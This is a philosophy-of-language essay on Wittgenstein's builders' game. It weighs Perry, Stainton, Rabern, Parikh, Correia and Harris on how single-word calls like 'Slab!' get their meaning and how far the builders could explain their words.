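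This view, which Eli Dresner calls "sentence priority", is about what gives words their meanings, not which meanings they have. Robert Stainton reconstructs one argument for it in *Perry, Wittgenstein's builders, and metasemantics* (2009).

1. Meaning comes from using expressions to perform speech acts, such as statements, requests and commands.
2. People can perform speech acts only with complete sentences, never with mere words.
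3. If both of these are true, the meaning of words derives entirely from the use of sentences.
4. If the meaning of words derives entirely from the use of sentences, then facts about what words mean derive from facts about what sentences containing them mean.
5. So facts about what words mean derive from facts about what those sentences mean.

The argument is that all this holds necessarily, so a single possible language in which people gave orders with single words rather than sentences would refute it, however unlike any real language it was. In 1994 the American philosopher John Perry argued that Wittgenstein had already described one. On Perry's account, every utterance in the builders' game is a command that consists of a noun, and B carries it out if he passes A a stone of the type the noun designates. The nouns never occur in sentences, so they cannot get their meaning from sentences.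 Perry thinks his opponents have confused the importance of a kind of act with the importance of a kind of expression. Even if A must give a whole command, he can do so with a single noun.

Perry expected the reply that "Slab!" is a one-word sentence. He thinks people say this because the call conveys a complete thought, but the circumstances may supply part of that thought. The words only have to distinguish one command from another. He adds a story in which A grows frail and B learns the trade. In the morning B still fetches stones, but later in the day he puts them into the wall himself. Once A has shown B the new routine, A can keep using the same four words. When A calls "Block", B now puts a block into place, though it seems natural to suppose the word means what it always did.

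Dresner replies that it depends on whether the builders have only these four words. Suppose they do. Some monkeys give a particular cry when a lion approaches. We would say that the monkeys react to one another's cries, and that we have to mention lions to describe their reactions, but we would not call the cry a noun that refers to lions. Nothing in §2 entitles us to say more about the builders. The four words look like nouns because they are English nouns. If the calls had been "filpt", "tywi", "avopi" and "ult", nobody would have been tempted to assign them a part of speech.

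If the builders also have a fuller language, "slab" may be a real noun. But A and B then use it in sentences too, so a defender of sentence priority can say that the word gets its meaning from its use in sentences and that the bare call depends on this use. Dresner concludes that Perry's argument fails in both cases.

Stainton agrees with Perry that people can perform speech acts with words alone, but thinks the builders are the wrong example. A word in a human language combines with other words by rules to form larger expressions, and belongs to a category such as noun or verb. The builders' sounds do neither. Stainton imagines a version of the game in which A raises his right hand for a slab and his left for a pillar, and points right for a block and left for a beam. Nobody would call these gestures nouns, though A uses them just as he used the calls.

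He also finds that the builders' call doesn't have the kind of meaning the English word "slab" has. The English word can be used in orders, questions and statements but is none of these by itself, whereas the call is always an order. Its content is *that you bring me a slab*, rather than just *slab*, so he would translate it as "Bring me a slab".

Perry's story about the wall does not persuade Stainton. The call might be ambiguous, meaning "Bring me a block" in the morning and "Place a block there" in the afternoon, or it might always mean "Bring me a block or place a block there". Both accounts fit everything the builders do. Stainton accepts a distinction in English between what a word means and what a speaker does with it, because we need it anyway to explain metaphor and indirect requests. But the builders' game is too simple to provide independent grounds for it.

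This is right as Perry tells the story, but another episode would help him. Suppose A teaches B a fifth word, "arch", in the morning, when B only fetches. If B then responds to the afternoon call by putting an arch in the wall, without another lesson, he has carried something over from one routine to the other. The theorist would then have some reason to write a single entry for "arch" and describe the two routines separately. This would suggest that the call has a meaning narrower than either order, though it would not make "arch" a noun like ours.

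Stainton thinks the extended language of §8 would not serve Perry any better, even though its signs combine, because nothing in that language settles whether "slab" corresponds to our "slab", to "slabs" or to "slab stuff". One could stipulate a language in which people used words with every feature of English words but never used sentences, though that would assume what Perry has to prove.

Stainton's own refutation of the argument uses examples from ordinary English. People order coffee by saying "Coffee. Black. No sugar", and answer "Canadian" when an official asks their citizenship. The same words occur in sentences, and here people perform speech acts with the words alone. An opponent may say that such remarks are elliptical. If this means only that the speaker conveys more than the words express, Stainton agrees, and the premise that speech acts need sentences is false. If it means that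 the speaker produced a whole sentence with silent parts, Stainton thinks the linguistic evidence is mostly against it, though he admits that further evidence could change this.

Sentence priority could still hold in another form. Perhaps we can order with "Coffee" only because we already have sentences about coffee. Stainton answers that we would still be using words to perform speech acts, so the original argument fails and defenders of sentence priority would need a new one.

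For English, Stainton's examples are better than Perry's, because nobody can deny that "coffee" is a word. But they don't help with the builders, who have no sentences from which a word could borrow its meaning. Someone might object on Perry's behalf that a possible language need not have words like ours. Stainton replies that the dispute is about how *our* words get their meaning, and that an account of a different kind of language wouldn't explain this, just as an account of how drawings represent things wouldn't explain the word "several". This is a fair reply to Perry, but it leaves open whether a sound that is not a word in our sense could refer to slabs. From §2 we can say at most that B has to bring a slab when he hears "Slab!"

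### What the translation adds

"Bring me a slab" is the best short English translation of the call, but each of its words adds something the builders cannot express.

In English, "bring" rules out "take away" and "hide". When A calls for a stone, B only ever brings it, and the builders have no sign for doing anything else with it. "Bring" therefore makes explicit something that they do but never mention. The same is true of "a", as long as B brings one stone at each call, because A has no way to order two slabs at once in the four-word language.

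Translating "Slab!" as "Bring me a slab" may draw a distinction that nothing in the builders' behaviour reflects. A normally stands at the wall, so B brings the stone to A and to the wall at the same time. If A walked away after calling, B would have to either follow him with the slab or take it to the wall. Unless something like this has happened, nothing the builders do shows whether the call means "Bring me a slab" or "Bring a slab to the wall". A theorist translating the call into English has to choose between the two, but B has never had to choose and has no words for asking which is meant.

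The noun "slab" adds more than any other part of the translation. An English speaker who understands it can say that a slab is cracked, or that there are none left. The builders can act on such facts, since B may come back empty-handed and A may throw a cracked slab away, but they cannot state them. If the theorist writes "slab" as a separate part of the translation, a reader will assume the builders can state them.

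The theorist can avoid some of this by describing the call instead of translating it, saying that when A calls "Slab!", B is to bring a slab to where A is building. This description still uses many English distinctions, but it applies them to what the men do and does not suggest that the call has corresponding parts. A formal theory may still need such parts, and Rabern's supplies some of them as words the builders never speak. Only Wittgenstein's suggestion that a man who says "Slab!" means "Slab!" repeats the call unchanged. Even this suggestion uses a word the builders lack, "means", and it does not help a newcomer who has not learned the call.

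## Two formal theories of what the builders' words mean

A theorist who translates "Slab!" as "Bring me a slab" has to account for the three words that A never says. Brian Rabern treats such words as a silent part of the call. Rohit Parikh, in *From Language Games to Social Software*, treats them as part of the game, something B knows before A calls. Both theories fit everything the builders ordinarily do, but so does a list that pairs each of the four calls with a type of stone.

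### Sixteen clauses for 150 orders

In §10 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what the words of the extended language signify, and suggests that only their use could show this. Rabern answers with a compositional semantics, a theory that gives each word a meaning and derives the meaning of a sentence from its words and how they combine. To the extent that Wittgenstein meant the builders to cast doubt on Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell's logical approach to language, Rabern wants to show that modern descendants of that approach can handle the builders' language. He expected this to be "fairly trivial", but left it unfinished.

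For simplicity, Rabern gives the builders only the letters "a" to "d", a green and a red colour sample, and A's two index fingers for pointing. He counts the samples and the pointing as signs of the language, not as part of the surroundings. Wittgenstein supports this with a good example in §16. If someone says "Pronounce the word 'the'", the second "the" belongs to the sentence, but it is also a sample of the sound the speaker wants to hear.

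In Rabern's grammar, A has to specify some stones and a place. He specifies the stones either with a letter and a noun, adding a colour sample if he likes, or with "this" and one of two pointing fingers. He specifies the place with "there" and one of the two fingers, or leaves it out to mean "here". Four letters, four nouns and three choices of colour (green, red or none) make 48 ways to specify stones, and "this" with either finger adds two. Since there are three ways to specify the place, the grammar produces 150 forms of order.

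The whole theory has only sixteen clauses. Slightly simplified, these are the ones B's theorist needs for the order "b, slab, there", given with the red sample:

- ⟦slab⟧ = λx. x is a slab
- ⟦red sample⟧ = λP. λx. x is red and x ∈ P
- ⟦b⟧ = λP. λQ. #(P ∩ Q) = 2
- ⟦put⟧ = λx. λy. B puts y at x
- ⟦there⟧ = the place to which A is pointing

The double brackets stand for the meaning of the sign inside them. The Greek letter λ (lambda) introduces a function. The letter after the λ stands for the function's input, and what follows the dot is its output. So the meaning of "slab" is a function that takes in a thing, x, and gives back "true" if x is a slab and "false" if it is not. This function separates slabs from everything else, so we can also think of it as the class of slabs. P and Q stand for classes of this kind. "x ∈ P" means that x belongs to P, "P ∩ Q" is the class of things that belong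 to both, and "#" gives the number of things in a class.

The calculation for the order goes like this.

1. "Slab" gives the class of slabs.
2. The red sample narrows this to the class of red slabs.
3. "b" turns the class of red slabs into a condition on a second class, that exactly two things belong to both.
4. A's finger fixes a place, and "put" combines with it to give the class of things that B puts there.
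5. Applying the condition from step 3 to this class gives #(red slabs ∩ things B puts there) = 2.

In words, the number of red slabs that B puts at that spot is two. Every step combines meanings by applying a function to an argument. Rabern wants to use only this method as far as he can, an ambition he traces to Frege.

Rabern's clauses don't fit the building site very well in one respect, because they let each of A's index fingers pick out only one place per order. For "this, there", A must therefore point to the stone with one hand and to its destination with the other. If he points with the same finger twice, as most people would, the clauses give the stone and the destination the same position, and the order is to put the stone where it already is. This isn't a deep objection, because the theorist could let the finger's direction change during an order.

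### The words that nobody speaks

The builders never say "put". Rabern adds it as a silent verb because the natural English translation of an order like theirs, such as "Put exactly three green slabs there", contains a verb. He mentions that he could instead have included the same material in the meaning of "there", in the meaning of a phrase such as "c slab", or in the rule for combining the two. That makes four theories that give the same results for the same orders. He prefers the silent verb because it keeps "there" a simple pointing word and avoids a second rule of combination. These are reasons of neatness, and nothing A or B does bears on them.

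The bare call leaves more unspoken than the longer orders do. Rabern assumes that its "slab" is the same noun as in those orders and therefore gives the call the same structure, with an unspoken "a" for the number and an unspoken "here" for the place. The full sentence is "a slab put here", of which only "slab" is spoken. It means that the number of slabs B puts here is one.

For the extended language the assumption is reasonable, since nobody would expect B to learn "slab" twice. The builders of §2 have no orders longer than one word for the call to resemble. They also have no numerals, yet a theorist who applies this analysis to them credits them with a sign for the number one. The silent "here" even settles whether B should bring the slab to A or to the wall, which the builders' behaviour may leave open. It refers to the place where A calls, so B should leave the slab at the wall if A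 called from there.

The word "exactly" causes another difficulty. Suppose A calls "Slab!" twice and B brings two slabs. If both calls cover the whole morning, B has made both statements false by doing what A wanted, because B has now put two slabs there. The clauses contain no times, so a finished version would have to tie each call to its own stretch of the morning.

In §22, Wittgenstein criticizes Frege's account of assertion with a point that also applies to silent words. We could write every statement as a question followed by "Yes", as in "Is it raining? Yes!", but this would not show that every statement contains a question. Similarly, a theorist may be able to write "put" and "here" into every call without showing that the calls contain those words. Rabern could accept this, since he presents his analysis as one natural option and declines to draw any large conclusions from it.

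### Turning the statement into an order

The calculation ends in a statement that is true if B puts two red slabs at the spot and false otherwise. The same statement could also be a bystander's prediction or an entry in the site diary. Rabern admits that he still has to explain how the statement becomes an order, and suggests an account by the linguist Paul Portner in which an order adds an action to the hearer's "To-Do List".

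*Imperatives* (Kaufmann 2019) reviews several older proposals. In 1967 Erik Stenius proposed that orders and statements share a common core, the "sentence radical", and differ in the rules for using it. Speakers should make a statement only if its radical is true, whereas hearers should respond to an order by making its radical true. David Lewis suggested treating "Open the door" as "I order you to open the door", which is true if the speaker gives that order. Richard Montague proposed giving orders fulfilment conditions instead of truth conditions.

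Stenius's rule seems the best of these for the builders. Kaufmann reports the objection that Stenius's approach fails to distinguish different kinds of question, but the builders ask no questions. On Lewis's proposal, A's call is true as soon as A has given the order, even if B is asleep, so its truth depends on what A has done, not on what B has to do. Montague's proposal does concern what B has to do, but Kaufmann points out that anyone who adopts it must still explain how conditions of fulfilment are connected with directing people to fulfil them. *Imperatives in a dynamic pragmatics* treats the two separately, taking an imperative's content to be the conditions for realizing it and its directive force to come from its role in conversation.

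Wittgenstein has his own version of the contrast between a core and its use. He imagines a picture of a boxer, which a trainer could use to show a pupil how to stand, or how not to stand, and a reporter could use to show how some man once stood. The builders use their signs only to give orders, so the theorist gains little by separating the core from its use. The separation would be more useful in the game of §21, in which A asks how many slabs are in a pile and B reports "Five slabs". A could use the same words to give an order, and Wittgenstein says that the difference between the order and the report lies in the part the words play in the game.

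### One action out of several

Parikh does without the statement. He begins from Wittgenstein's comparison of words with the tools in a toolbox, which was meant to show how varied words are. Parikh replies that the contents of the toolbox are still all tools, and that we would be surprised to find lipstick among them. He thinks the builders' words also have something in common, because each one selects one of a range of actions the hearer already knows he might be about to take.

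In the original game, the fetching game, B always brings a stone to A. The order therefore has the form "Bring x to me", and the call supplies x. B has four possible actions: bringing a block, a pillar, a slab or a beam. If B brings a slab when A calls "Slab!", and A is happy with that, then according to Parikh "slab" means slab in this game.

Whether A is happy matters because the words could have gone with different actions. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the four words with the four actions, each word with a different action. If A called "Slab!", B brought a pillar, and A was happy, "slab" would mean pillar in that version of the game.

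Parikh then keeps the words but changes the actions. The stones now lie at A's feet, and a box stands some distance away. When A calls "Slab!", B takes a slab from the pile and puts it in the box. B moves a slab in both this game and the fetching game, but here he takes it away from A instead of bringing it to him. Parikh thinks we are free to say either that "slab" means the same in both games or that it doesn't.

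A and B cannot play both games at once with only four words, because B would not know whether to bring a slab or take one away. Parikh therefore combines the games by adding the words "here" and "there". B brings a slab to A when he hears "slab, here" and puts a pillar in the box when he hears "pillar, there". There are now eight possible actions, and a noun alone no longer determines which one B should perform.

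Parikh uses this to explain why "Slab!" seems short for something. "Slab!" in the fetching game and "slab, here" in the combined game produce the same action, but the longer order selects that action from a larger range. English is an enormous game, so English speakers find it hard not to hear "Slab!" as an abbreviation. Even "Bring me a slab" is not complete. If A has two assistants, Beth and Carl, Beth may well ask which of them he means.

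The range of actions can also show that two words differ even if they have had the same effect so far. Suppose A stands by a chair and says either "slab, box" or "slab, there", and B puts the slab in the box in both cases. If this never changes, Parikh is willing to say that "there" means "box". But when A walks over to the box, B takes the slab to the chair on hearing "slab, there" and still puts it in the box on hearing "slab, box". An onlooker who left before A moved would have had no reason to write different entries for the two words.

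Parikh admits that no speaker could explain a whole game in words. Hearers learn which actions are possible by living in a society, and this takes training. His example is Alex, a parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught to name things. Hearing "spoon" whenever he saw a spoon might lead Alex to associate the two, but it would not show him what to do with that association. Pepperberg therefore let him watch her ask another person "What is this?" The person got the spoon for saying "spoon" and lost it for saying anything else. After a while Alex could answer the question himself. This agrees with Wittgenstein's remark in §6 that pointing produces an understanding of a word only together with a particular training.

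The theorist has to decide what the range is. If A and B have only ever played the fetching game, their range may be just four ways of bringing a stone, or it may also include four ways of taking one away, which A never happens to order. The calls and the fetching look the same in either case. Parikh therefore has to set limits to the game that nobody has described, much as Rabern has to add words that nobody speaks.

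### The same four calls

The simplest rival to both theories is a list theory, which has a separate clause for each whole order. *Meaningful play* (Correia 2019) shows how to treat the four-word language this way, as a signalling game, a kind of model David Lewis introduced in 1969. A needs one of the four stones and chooses a word, and B hears the word and chooses a stone. The pair score 1 if B chooses the stone A needs and 0 otherwise. The model contains no nouns, verbs or statements.

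Each man's policy picks one of four options in each of four cases, so he has 4⁴ = 256 possible policies, and the two men together have 256² = 65,536 combinations. Exactly 24 of these combinations score 1 every time, and they correspond to Parikh's 24 pairings. The builders' actual practice is one of the 24, and the list theory is just a description of it.

Suppose A calls for a pillar, a slab, a block and a beam, in that order. A theorist using the list looks up each call and finds the stone beside it. A theorist using Parikh's theory starts from four ways of bringing a stone and uses each call to select one. A theorist using Rabern's works out that the number of pillars B puts here is to be one, does the same for slabs, blocks and beams, and uses Stenius's rule to turn each result into an order. All three predict that B will bring the four stones A called for.

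| Theory | Result for "Slab!" | What the four calls require | What the builders get credit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | B is to hand over a slab | Four clauses | Four pairings of a call with a stone |
| Parikh | Of four ways of bringing a stone, B is to choose bringing a slab | Four clauses and a description of the range of actions | A common routine, and words that select from it |
| Rabern | B is to make it true that the number of slabs he puts here is one | Seven clauses and a rule for orders | Nouns, a number, a verb, a place, and statements to make true |

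No record of successful deliveries could be evidence for one row of this table over another. The list is the shortest, which gives the theorist a reason to write it down rather than the others, but the length of a description has no effect on how B fetches stones.

An unusual delivery might help us choose between the theories. Suppose A calls "Slab!" and B brings a slab and a beam. B has obeyed according to Rabern's clauses, since he has put exactly one slab there and the order sets no condition on beams. For Parikh, B has not done what A ordered, because bringing both stones is not among the four actions from which the call selects. If A sends the beam back with a scowl, that is some evidence for Parikh's theory. But a defender of Rabern can reply that A got the slab he ordered and is annoyed about something else, and A has no words to settle the matter.

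The theories differ more clearly when the game switches to the box game, but only in how much the theorist has to rewrite. The list needs four new entries. Parikh replaces the range of actions, and the four words select from the new range as before. Rabern's theory could keep all the nouns and replace the silent "here" with a silent word for the box. John Perry's story about the ageing builder has the same form, and Perry spoke of a different "family of actions". When Stainton replied that "Block!" might be ambiguous or might have an either-or meaning, he was in effect defending the list.

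### Where the extended language makes a difference

The list loses its advantage once orders have parts. Rabern's sixteen clauses cover 150 forms of order, and a list would need an entry for each. Suppose the theorist has watched A order green slabs and red beams, but never green beams. A now holds up the green sample and says "c, beam, there". A list of the orders given so far has no entry for this order. A structured theory, which derives the meanings of orders from clauses for single words, predicts that B will put three green beams at the spot A indicates.

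The theorist could write out all 150 entries beforehand, and the two theories would again agree. But the easiest way to write such a list is to work out the entries from the meanings of the words. Whether B does anything comparable is a separate question.

Pointing is harder to cover with a list, because A can point to any spot on the site and no list would include every spot. The theorist has to write that B is to take the stones wherever A points, which is already a general clause for "there" rather than an entry for a whole order.

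The colour samples are a problem for Rabern too. In §8, B takes slabs of the same colour as the sample. If A holds up an ochre sample for the first time, B can compare it with the stones and bring ochre slabs. Rabern gives the green and red samples a clause each, as he does with "slab" and "beam", so he has no clause for the ochre one. He could replace both clauses with a single rule about matching the sample, but then the sample would no longer work like a colour word. Correia also finds samples hard to fit into a signalling game, because they would need a special role among the messages.

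Parikh's theory handles most of the extended language by adding more gaps. A letter selects how many stones to move, a sample selects their colour, a noun their kind, and "there" their destination. Parikh says that if A only ever ordered red apples, the number-word alone would be enough, just as the noun is enough in the fetching game. He refuses to treat "red" as a predicate, a word that is true of some things and false of others. For Rabern, the meaning of the red sample depends on which things are red. As long as A only gives orders, this difference need not affect what B brings to the wall.

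The difference between the two theories would matter if the builders began to make reports. When B says "Five slabs" in the game of §21, he is reporting how many slabs are in a pile, not choosing an action for A. A theorist who follows Rabern can reuse the noun, replace "the things B puts there" with "the things in the pile", and add a clause for "five". Parikh has a further account for such cases, in which an assertion changes what the hearer believes and so affects what the hearer does. His example is someone who has been told to feed the hungry and learns that Jack and Jill are hungry, but that Bill and Carol have had dinner. This account works, but it requires adding beliefs and preferences to a theory that began with stones and a choice of where to take them.

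### Descriptions that look alike

Wittgenstein's reservation in §10 applies to both theories. He says that putting the descriptions of words into the same form does not make their uses, which he calls "absolutely unlike", any more alike. In §14 he imagines someone who says that all tools modify something. A hammer modifies the position of a nail. Asked what a ruler modifies, this person answers, "Our knowledge of a thing's length". Wittgenstein asks what anyone would gain by talking like this.

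Rabern quotes the remark from §10 in a footnote and does not think his semantics conflicts with it. The formalism even helps him to some extent, because the clause for "slab" gives a class of things, the clause for "d" gives a relation between two classes, and the clause for "there" gives a place. Anyone who can read the symbols can see that the three words are different kinds of sign. But the philosopher Martin Stokhof, whom Correia quotes, thinks that many of Wittgenstein's criticisms of the *Tractatus* apply to formal semantics, partly because it assumes that one account of meaning can fit every language. The joke about tools applies more to Parikh, since "selects an action" fits a noun, a numeral and a pointing finger equally well.

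Both theories omit how B gets from the sign to the stones. In §8 he recites the alphabet and takes a slab at each letter. In §9 Wittgenstein mentions another way of teaching numerals, for groups small enough to take in at a glance. Parikh considers a grocer who picks up five apples at once without counting, and says that here too we can decide as we please whether this makes a difference, since the customer is unlikely to complain.

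The customer gets the same apples, but the difference can show up later. One tribe might recite the letters, while another has learnt to recognize groups of one to four. Rabern's clause for "d" is correct for both. If A, who has never needed more than four slabs, then says "e, slab, there", the assistant who recites goes one letter further and brings five, but the one who recognizes groups has never had a lesson on "e" and does not know how many to bring.

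## Using a word and saying what it means

The assistant who has never had a lesson on "e" cannot ask for one, because the extended language contains no questions. An English bricklayer who had never heard the word "lintel" would ask what it was, and somebody would hold one up or tell him it goes over a door. The builders cannot talk about their words at all. But a person who understands a word may be able to do more than one thing with it, and it helps to separate three abilities.

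- Using the word correctly: A calls "Slab!" when he needs a slab, and B brings one.
- Explaining the word by pointing or by example: a speaker shows a slab, or several slabs, to somebody who wants to know what the word means.
- Stating its meaning in words: a speaker says that a slab is a broad, flat piece of stone, or writes "'slab' means slab", as the theorist did.

The builders can use their words but can't say what the words mean. A clerk who had memorized the theorist's notebook could recite all four entries and still confuse beams with pillars on the site. English speakers don't have all three abilities for every word either. They can use "the", for example, but have trouble saying what it means.

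It is harder to say whether the builders have the second ability. A and B never explain anything at work. But the adults of the tribe in §6 point to a slab and say "slab" to a child, which is just what somebody explaining the word would do. In §27 Wittgenstein says that asking for a name and being given it is a separate language game that people have to learn. He calls the answer a *hinweisende Erklärung*, which is translated as "ostensive definition" but literally means "pointing explanation". So the adults point as somebody explaining the word would, but they don't have the language game in which pointing would explain it.

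### What a learner needs before pointing helps

Pointing is a legitimate way to explain a word. In §43, after his remark about meaning and use, Wittgenstein adds that people sometimes explain the meaning of a name by pointing to its bearer. In §28 he says that pointing to two nuts and saying "That is called 'two'" is a perfectly exact definition of the number two. But a learner may think that "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. If someone points to a person and says his name, the learner may also take it for the name of a colour, or even of a point of the compass.

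The teacher could say "This *number* is called 'two'" to show the learner what kind of word "two" is. But then the learner has to understand "number", and any words the teacher uses to explain it. Wittgenstein still allows that pointing can work. The teacher needs the extra word only if this learner would go wrong without it, and we find out how the learner took the explanation by watching how he uses the word afterwards.

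According to §30, pointing at something can explain a word when the learner already knows what part the word will play. If he knows that somebody is explaining a colour word, "That is called 'sepia'" will help him. In §31 Wittgenstein illustrates this with three people who hear "This is the king" while somebody shows them a chess piece.

1. The first has learned all the rules of chess but has never seen a set. He needs only the shape of the king, and now he has it.
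2. The second has learned chess by watching, starting with simpler board games, and has never learned or formulated a rule. If the pieces have an unfamiliar shape, "This is the king" tells him how to use this one.
3. The third is a beginner, whose teacher goes on to tell him how the king moves. The words define something for him only if he already knows what a piece in a game is.

The second player can use the explanation even though he doesn't know rules in the way the first player does. Wittgenstein says the place for the word was already prepared because the player is, in another sense, "already master of a game".

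B is much like this second player. He has mastered the fetching game without formulating any rules for it. If a fifth kind of stone arrives on the site, and A points to one and says "arch", B is ready to treat the word as another call to bring a stone.

In one respect B is even better prepared than an English speaker, because every word he knows goes with a kind of stone, and so he is unlikely to take "arch" for a number or a direction. The builders of §8 could make that mistake. If A points to two arches, B may think that "arch" is a new numeral, and A has no word like "number" or "stone" to correct him with. The more kinds of word a language has, the more ways its speakers can misunderstand pointing, and the more they need words for those kinds.

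In §32 Wittgenstein compares the child in Augustine's account to a traveller in a strange country who already has a language, but not the local one. B has no other language. In §31 Wittgenstein requires that anybody who asks for a name be able to do something with it once he has it. B can do this by the time he is at work, but he lacks the practice of asking for names.

### Examples and definitions

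In §§69–75, Wittgenstein uses the word "game" to argue that the second ability isn't inferior to the third, so a person who can only give examples of slabs can still say what a slab is. Asked what a game is, we would describe some games and perhaps add that these and similar things are called "games". We cannot give the exact boundary, but that isn't ignorance, because nobody has drawn one. The word is usable without one, just as people could measure in paces before anybody stipulated that a pace was 75 centimetres.

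Giving examples is also a proper way to explain a word, not a fallback for people who can't find a definition. If someone says "Stand roughly there" and points, he has specified a spot. He means his hearer to take the gesture in a certain way, and Wittgenstein says in §71 that we use examples of games like this too. The hearer may misunderstand, but he may misunderstand a general definition as well. An English mason explaining "slab" might do better to show an apprentice three slabs and a block that is almost one than to recite a dictionary definition.

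In §75 Wittgenstein asks what it is to know what a game is and be unable to say it. He suggests that his knowledge is "completely expressed in the explanations that I could give". He could describe various games, show how to make up others like them, and say that he would hardly count this or that as a game. The alternative he considers is that the knowledge is a definition the speaker has not yet formulated but would recognise if he heard it.

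The suggestion works well for English speakers, but B is an awkward case because he cannot give any of these explanations. The guiding idea of Baker and Hacker's commentary is that meaning, understanding and explanation are linked. If that is right, either B does not fully understand "slab" or something else must take the place of his explanations. The obvious candidate is what he brings and what he leaves in the stack, though this expresses his knowledge less completely than explanations would. B brings a slab for the wall, not as an example, and A cannot tell from it whether B would have brought a thicker one, whereas the English mason can say "and anything up to about this thick".

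The builders also might not recognise a more exact statement of what they had been doing. Suppose the theorist makes a slotted gauge and writes that a slab is a flat stone that fits through the slot. Every stone B has brought as a slab happens to fit, but A has never had to decide about a thicker one. In §76 Wittgenstein says that if somebody drew a sharp boundary around his concept of a game, he could not acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. He says the two concepts would be akin, like a picture made of blurred patches of colour and another of similar patches with clear edges. If B learned English, he could say the same about the gauge. The entry "'slab' means slab" is safer, as long as the English word is vague in the same places as the builders' call.

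In §78 Wittgenstein asks us to compare knowing and saying in three cases: how many feet high Mont Blanc is, how the word "game" is used, and how a clarinet sounds. Anyone surprised that a person can know something and be unable to say it is probably thinking of a case like Mont Blanc. Someone who claims to know the height but can't give a figure probably doesn't know it. But someone may know how a clarinet sounds, and distinguish it at once from an oboe, without being able to describe it.

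B's knowledge of "slab" looks more like knowing the sound of a clarinet. But the man who knows the clarinet has thousands of words and still can't describe its sound, while B lacks words even for what is easy to say, such as that slabs are flat and pillars are not. His silence may be due partly to the kind of knowledge he has and partly to his tiny vocabulary. We could try to separate the two by describing what he can do in as much detail as possible without crediting him with words he lacks, or by giving him some of the words and seeing what changes.

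### What the builders can tell apart

Harris tries the first of these. He calls the builders' language "Constructionese" and works out what A and B must be able to distinguish to keep building.

The builders must distinguish their own roles, since one calls and the other fetches, and they cannot swap. They must tell four kinds of stone apart, though not necessarily by the same features. A might go by shape and B by weight, as long as B brings the kind of stone A calls for. They must also tell the four calls apart. B never speaks and can do this by ear alone, while A has to be able to pronounce them.

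B must distinguish one slab from several, because he is to bring stones in the order A needs them, and A does not yet need a second slab. He must also distinguish bringing a slab from coming back with nothing. Finally, he must go each time A calls, rather than save up several calls and bring all the stones in one trip.

Yet Harris denies that the builders have the concepts "two", "four" or "one". Constructionese has no numerals, and our concept "one" belongs to a system in which it contrasts with "two", "three" and so on. He therefore describes B as distinguishing "at-least-one-pillar" from "more-than-one-pillar", and warns that removing the hyphens would bring the number concepts back in. B may tell one from several in different ways for different stones. Perhaps he can carry several blocks but only one pillar, so he would never need to think about how many pillars to bring.

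Similarly, we can say that A wants the stone *now*, but the builders have no word for "now". In the *Brown Book* Wittgenstein later adds one, which the teacher explains with a clock. The learner must wait to carry out the order until the hand reaches a certain point. Harris complains that this presupposes an understanding of clocks, and that "now" is not a convincing translation of the new sign.

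To us, the call "Block!" seems both to specify a kind of stone and to set B moving. Harris argues that for the builders these are one and the same. In his reconstruction, B just thinks "block", which consists in recognising the call and starting to do what it requires. He does not first think "Ah! That means he needs a block" and then set off. No moment of understanding comes between hearing the word and going to the stack, so B would have nothing to report even if he could.

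Harris cannot describe all this without using the concepts he denies to the builders, and he comes close to admitting it when he speaks of what "we are groping to describe". But he doesn't have to avoid them. A zoologist can say that a spider walks by moving its eight legs in two groups of four without implying that the spider can count. The numbers are part of the zoologist's description. In the same way, Harris can say that B distinguishes four calls without implying that B has the concept "four".

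The hyphens are therefore unnecessary as a precaution, but they also express the claim that B's ability to tell one pillar from several is separate from his ability to tell one block from several, which could be false. Suppose B learns the call for a fifth kind of stone, small enough for him to carry three at a time, and from the first day brings exactly one at each call. He would then be applying something he learned with the old stones to the new one, and the hyphens would misdescribe him, although he still could not count. Harris says only that the hyphenated description is the most we can assert if we are being parsimonious. That is reasonable, but it does not show that the builders lack anything more general.

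Harris's claim that classifying and prompting are one thing depends on how the builders learned their words. In the naming lessons of §7, pupils name stones without fetching them. A pupil who can both name a slab and fetch one has connected the word with the stone in two different ways. Harris leaves these lessons out, so his builders have only ever used words to get stones moved. The tribe of §6 has also used words in lessons, which brings it closer to being able to explain them.

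### A question, a correction and the word "means"

Let us start with Harris's builders, who have had no lessons, and add to their language one piece at a time.

The first addition is the question "What is this?", from the sixth game of the *Brown Book*. When B asks it about a new stone and A answers "This is an arch", Wittgenstein calls the answer an ostensive explanation. A now has the second ability, because he can point to a stone to tell B something B wants to know. B can learn a new word without being drilled in it. B can also ask about a thick slab, so the theorist can get A's opinion about a doubtful stone without waiting until A needs a stone.

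The question changes the old words too. When A answers "This is a slab", B must *not* go and fetch a slab. For the first time B has to recognise the word without acting on it, so even for Harris's builders, classifying a stone and being told to bring one are no longer the same thing. But the answer is still not clearly about the word, because the builders cannot distinguish "This is a slab" from "This is called 'slab'". In §38 Wittgenstein points out that "That is blue" can be a statement about an object or an explanation of the word "blue", and a note beside it adds that a person may get an explanation from what somebody intended as information.

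Next they get the word "no". A could already call "Slab!" when B arrived with a beam, but B could not be sure whether A wanted a slab instead of the beam or as well. With "No, slab!" A can reject the beam, but B still cannot tell from the call what he did wrong. He may have misheard the call, picked up the wrong stone in bad light, or never learned which stones are slabs, and only in the last case did he get the meaning wrong. A might even be correcting himself after calling "Beam!" by mistake.

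A "no" can tell someone about a tool rather than about a mistake. In §41, where A asks for tools by showing B their marks, Wittgenstein imagines a convention by which B shakes his head if the tool is broken.

A "no" comes closest to a remark about language if B can use it as well. Suppose A is looking straight at a gap in the wall that only a slab will fill, and calls "Beam!". B brings a slab and says "No, slab". He can correct A's word only because he has understood what A wanted in spite of it. Hertzberg's *In the Midst of Language* makes the same point about people who say "disinterested" when they mean "uninterested": we couldn't correct them unless we understood what they were trying to say. B is now doing more than obeying, since he has an opinion about which word A should have used, but he still can't explain why A should have used it.

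The last addition is the word "means", which at first makes little difference. If A says "'Slab' means" and points to a slab, he now makes it clear that he is talking about the word, but otherwise he only repeats the answer to B's question. If he says "'Slab' means slab", he gives the theorist's entry, but nobody on the site will learn anything from it.

The word "means" becomes useful when a man arrives from another tribe, whose builders call a slab a "gog". A can tell B that "gog" means slab, even if there isn't a slab in sight, and B will know what to bring when the stranger calls for a gog. A has then stated the meaning of a word in words, as the theorist did for A's own language.

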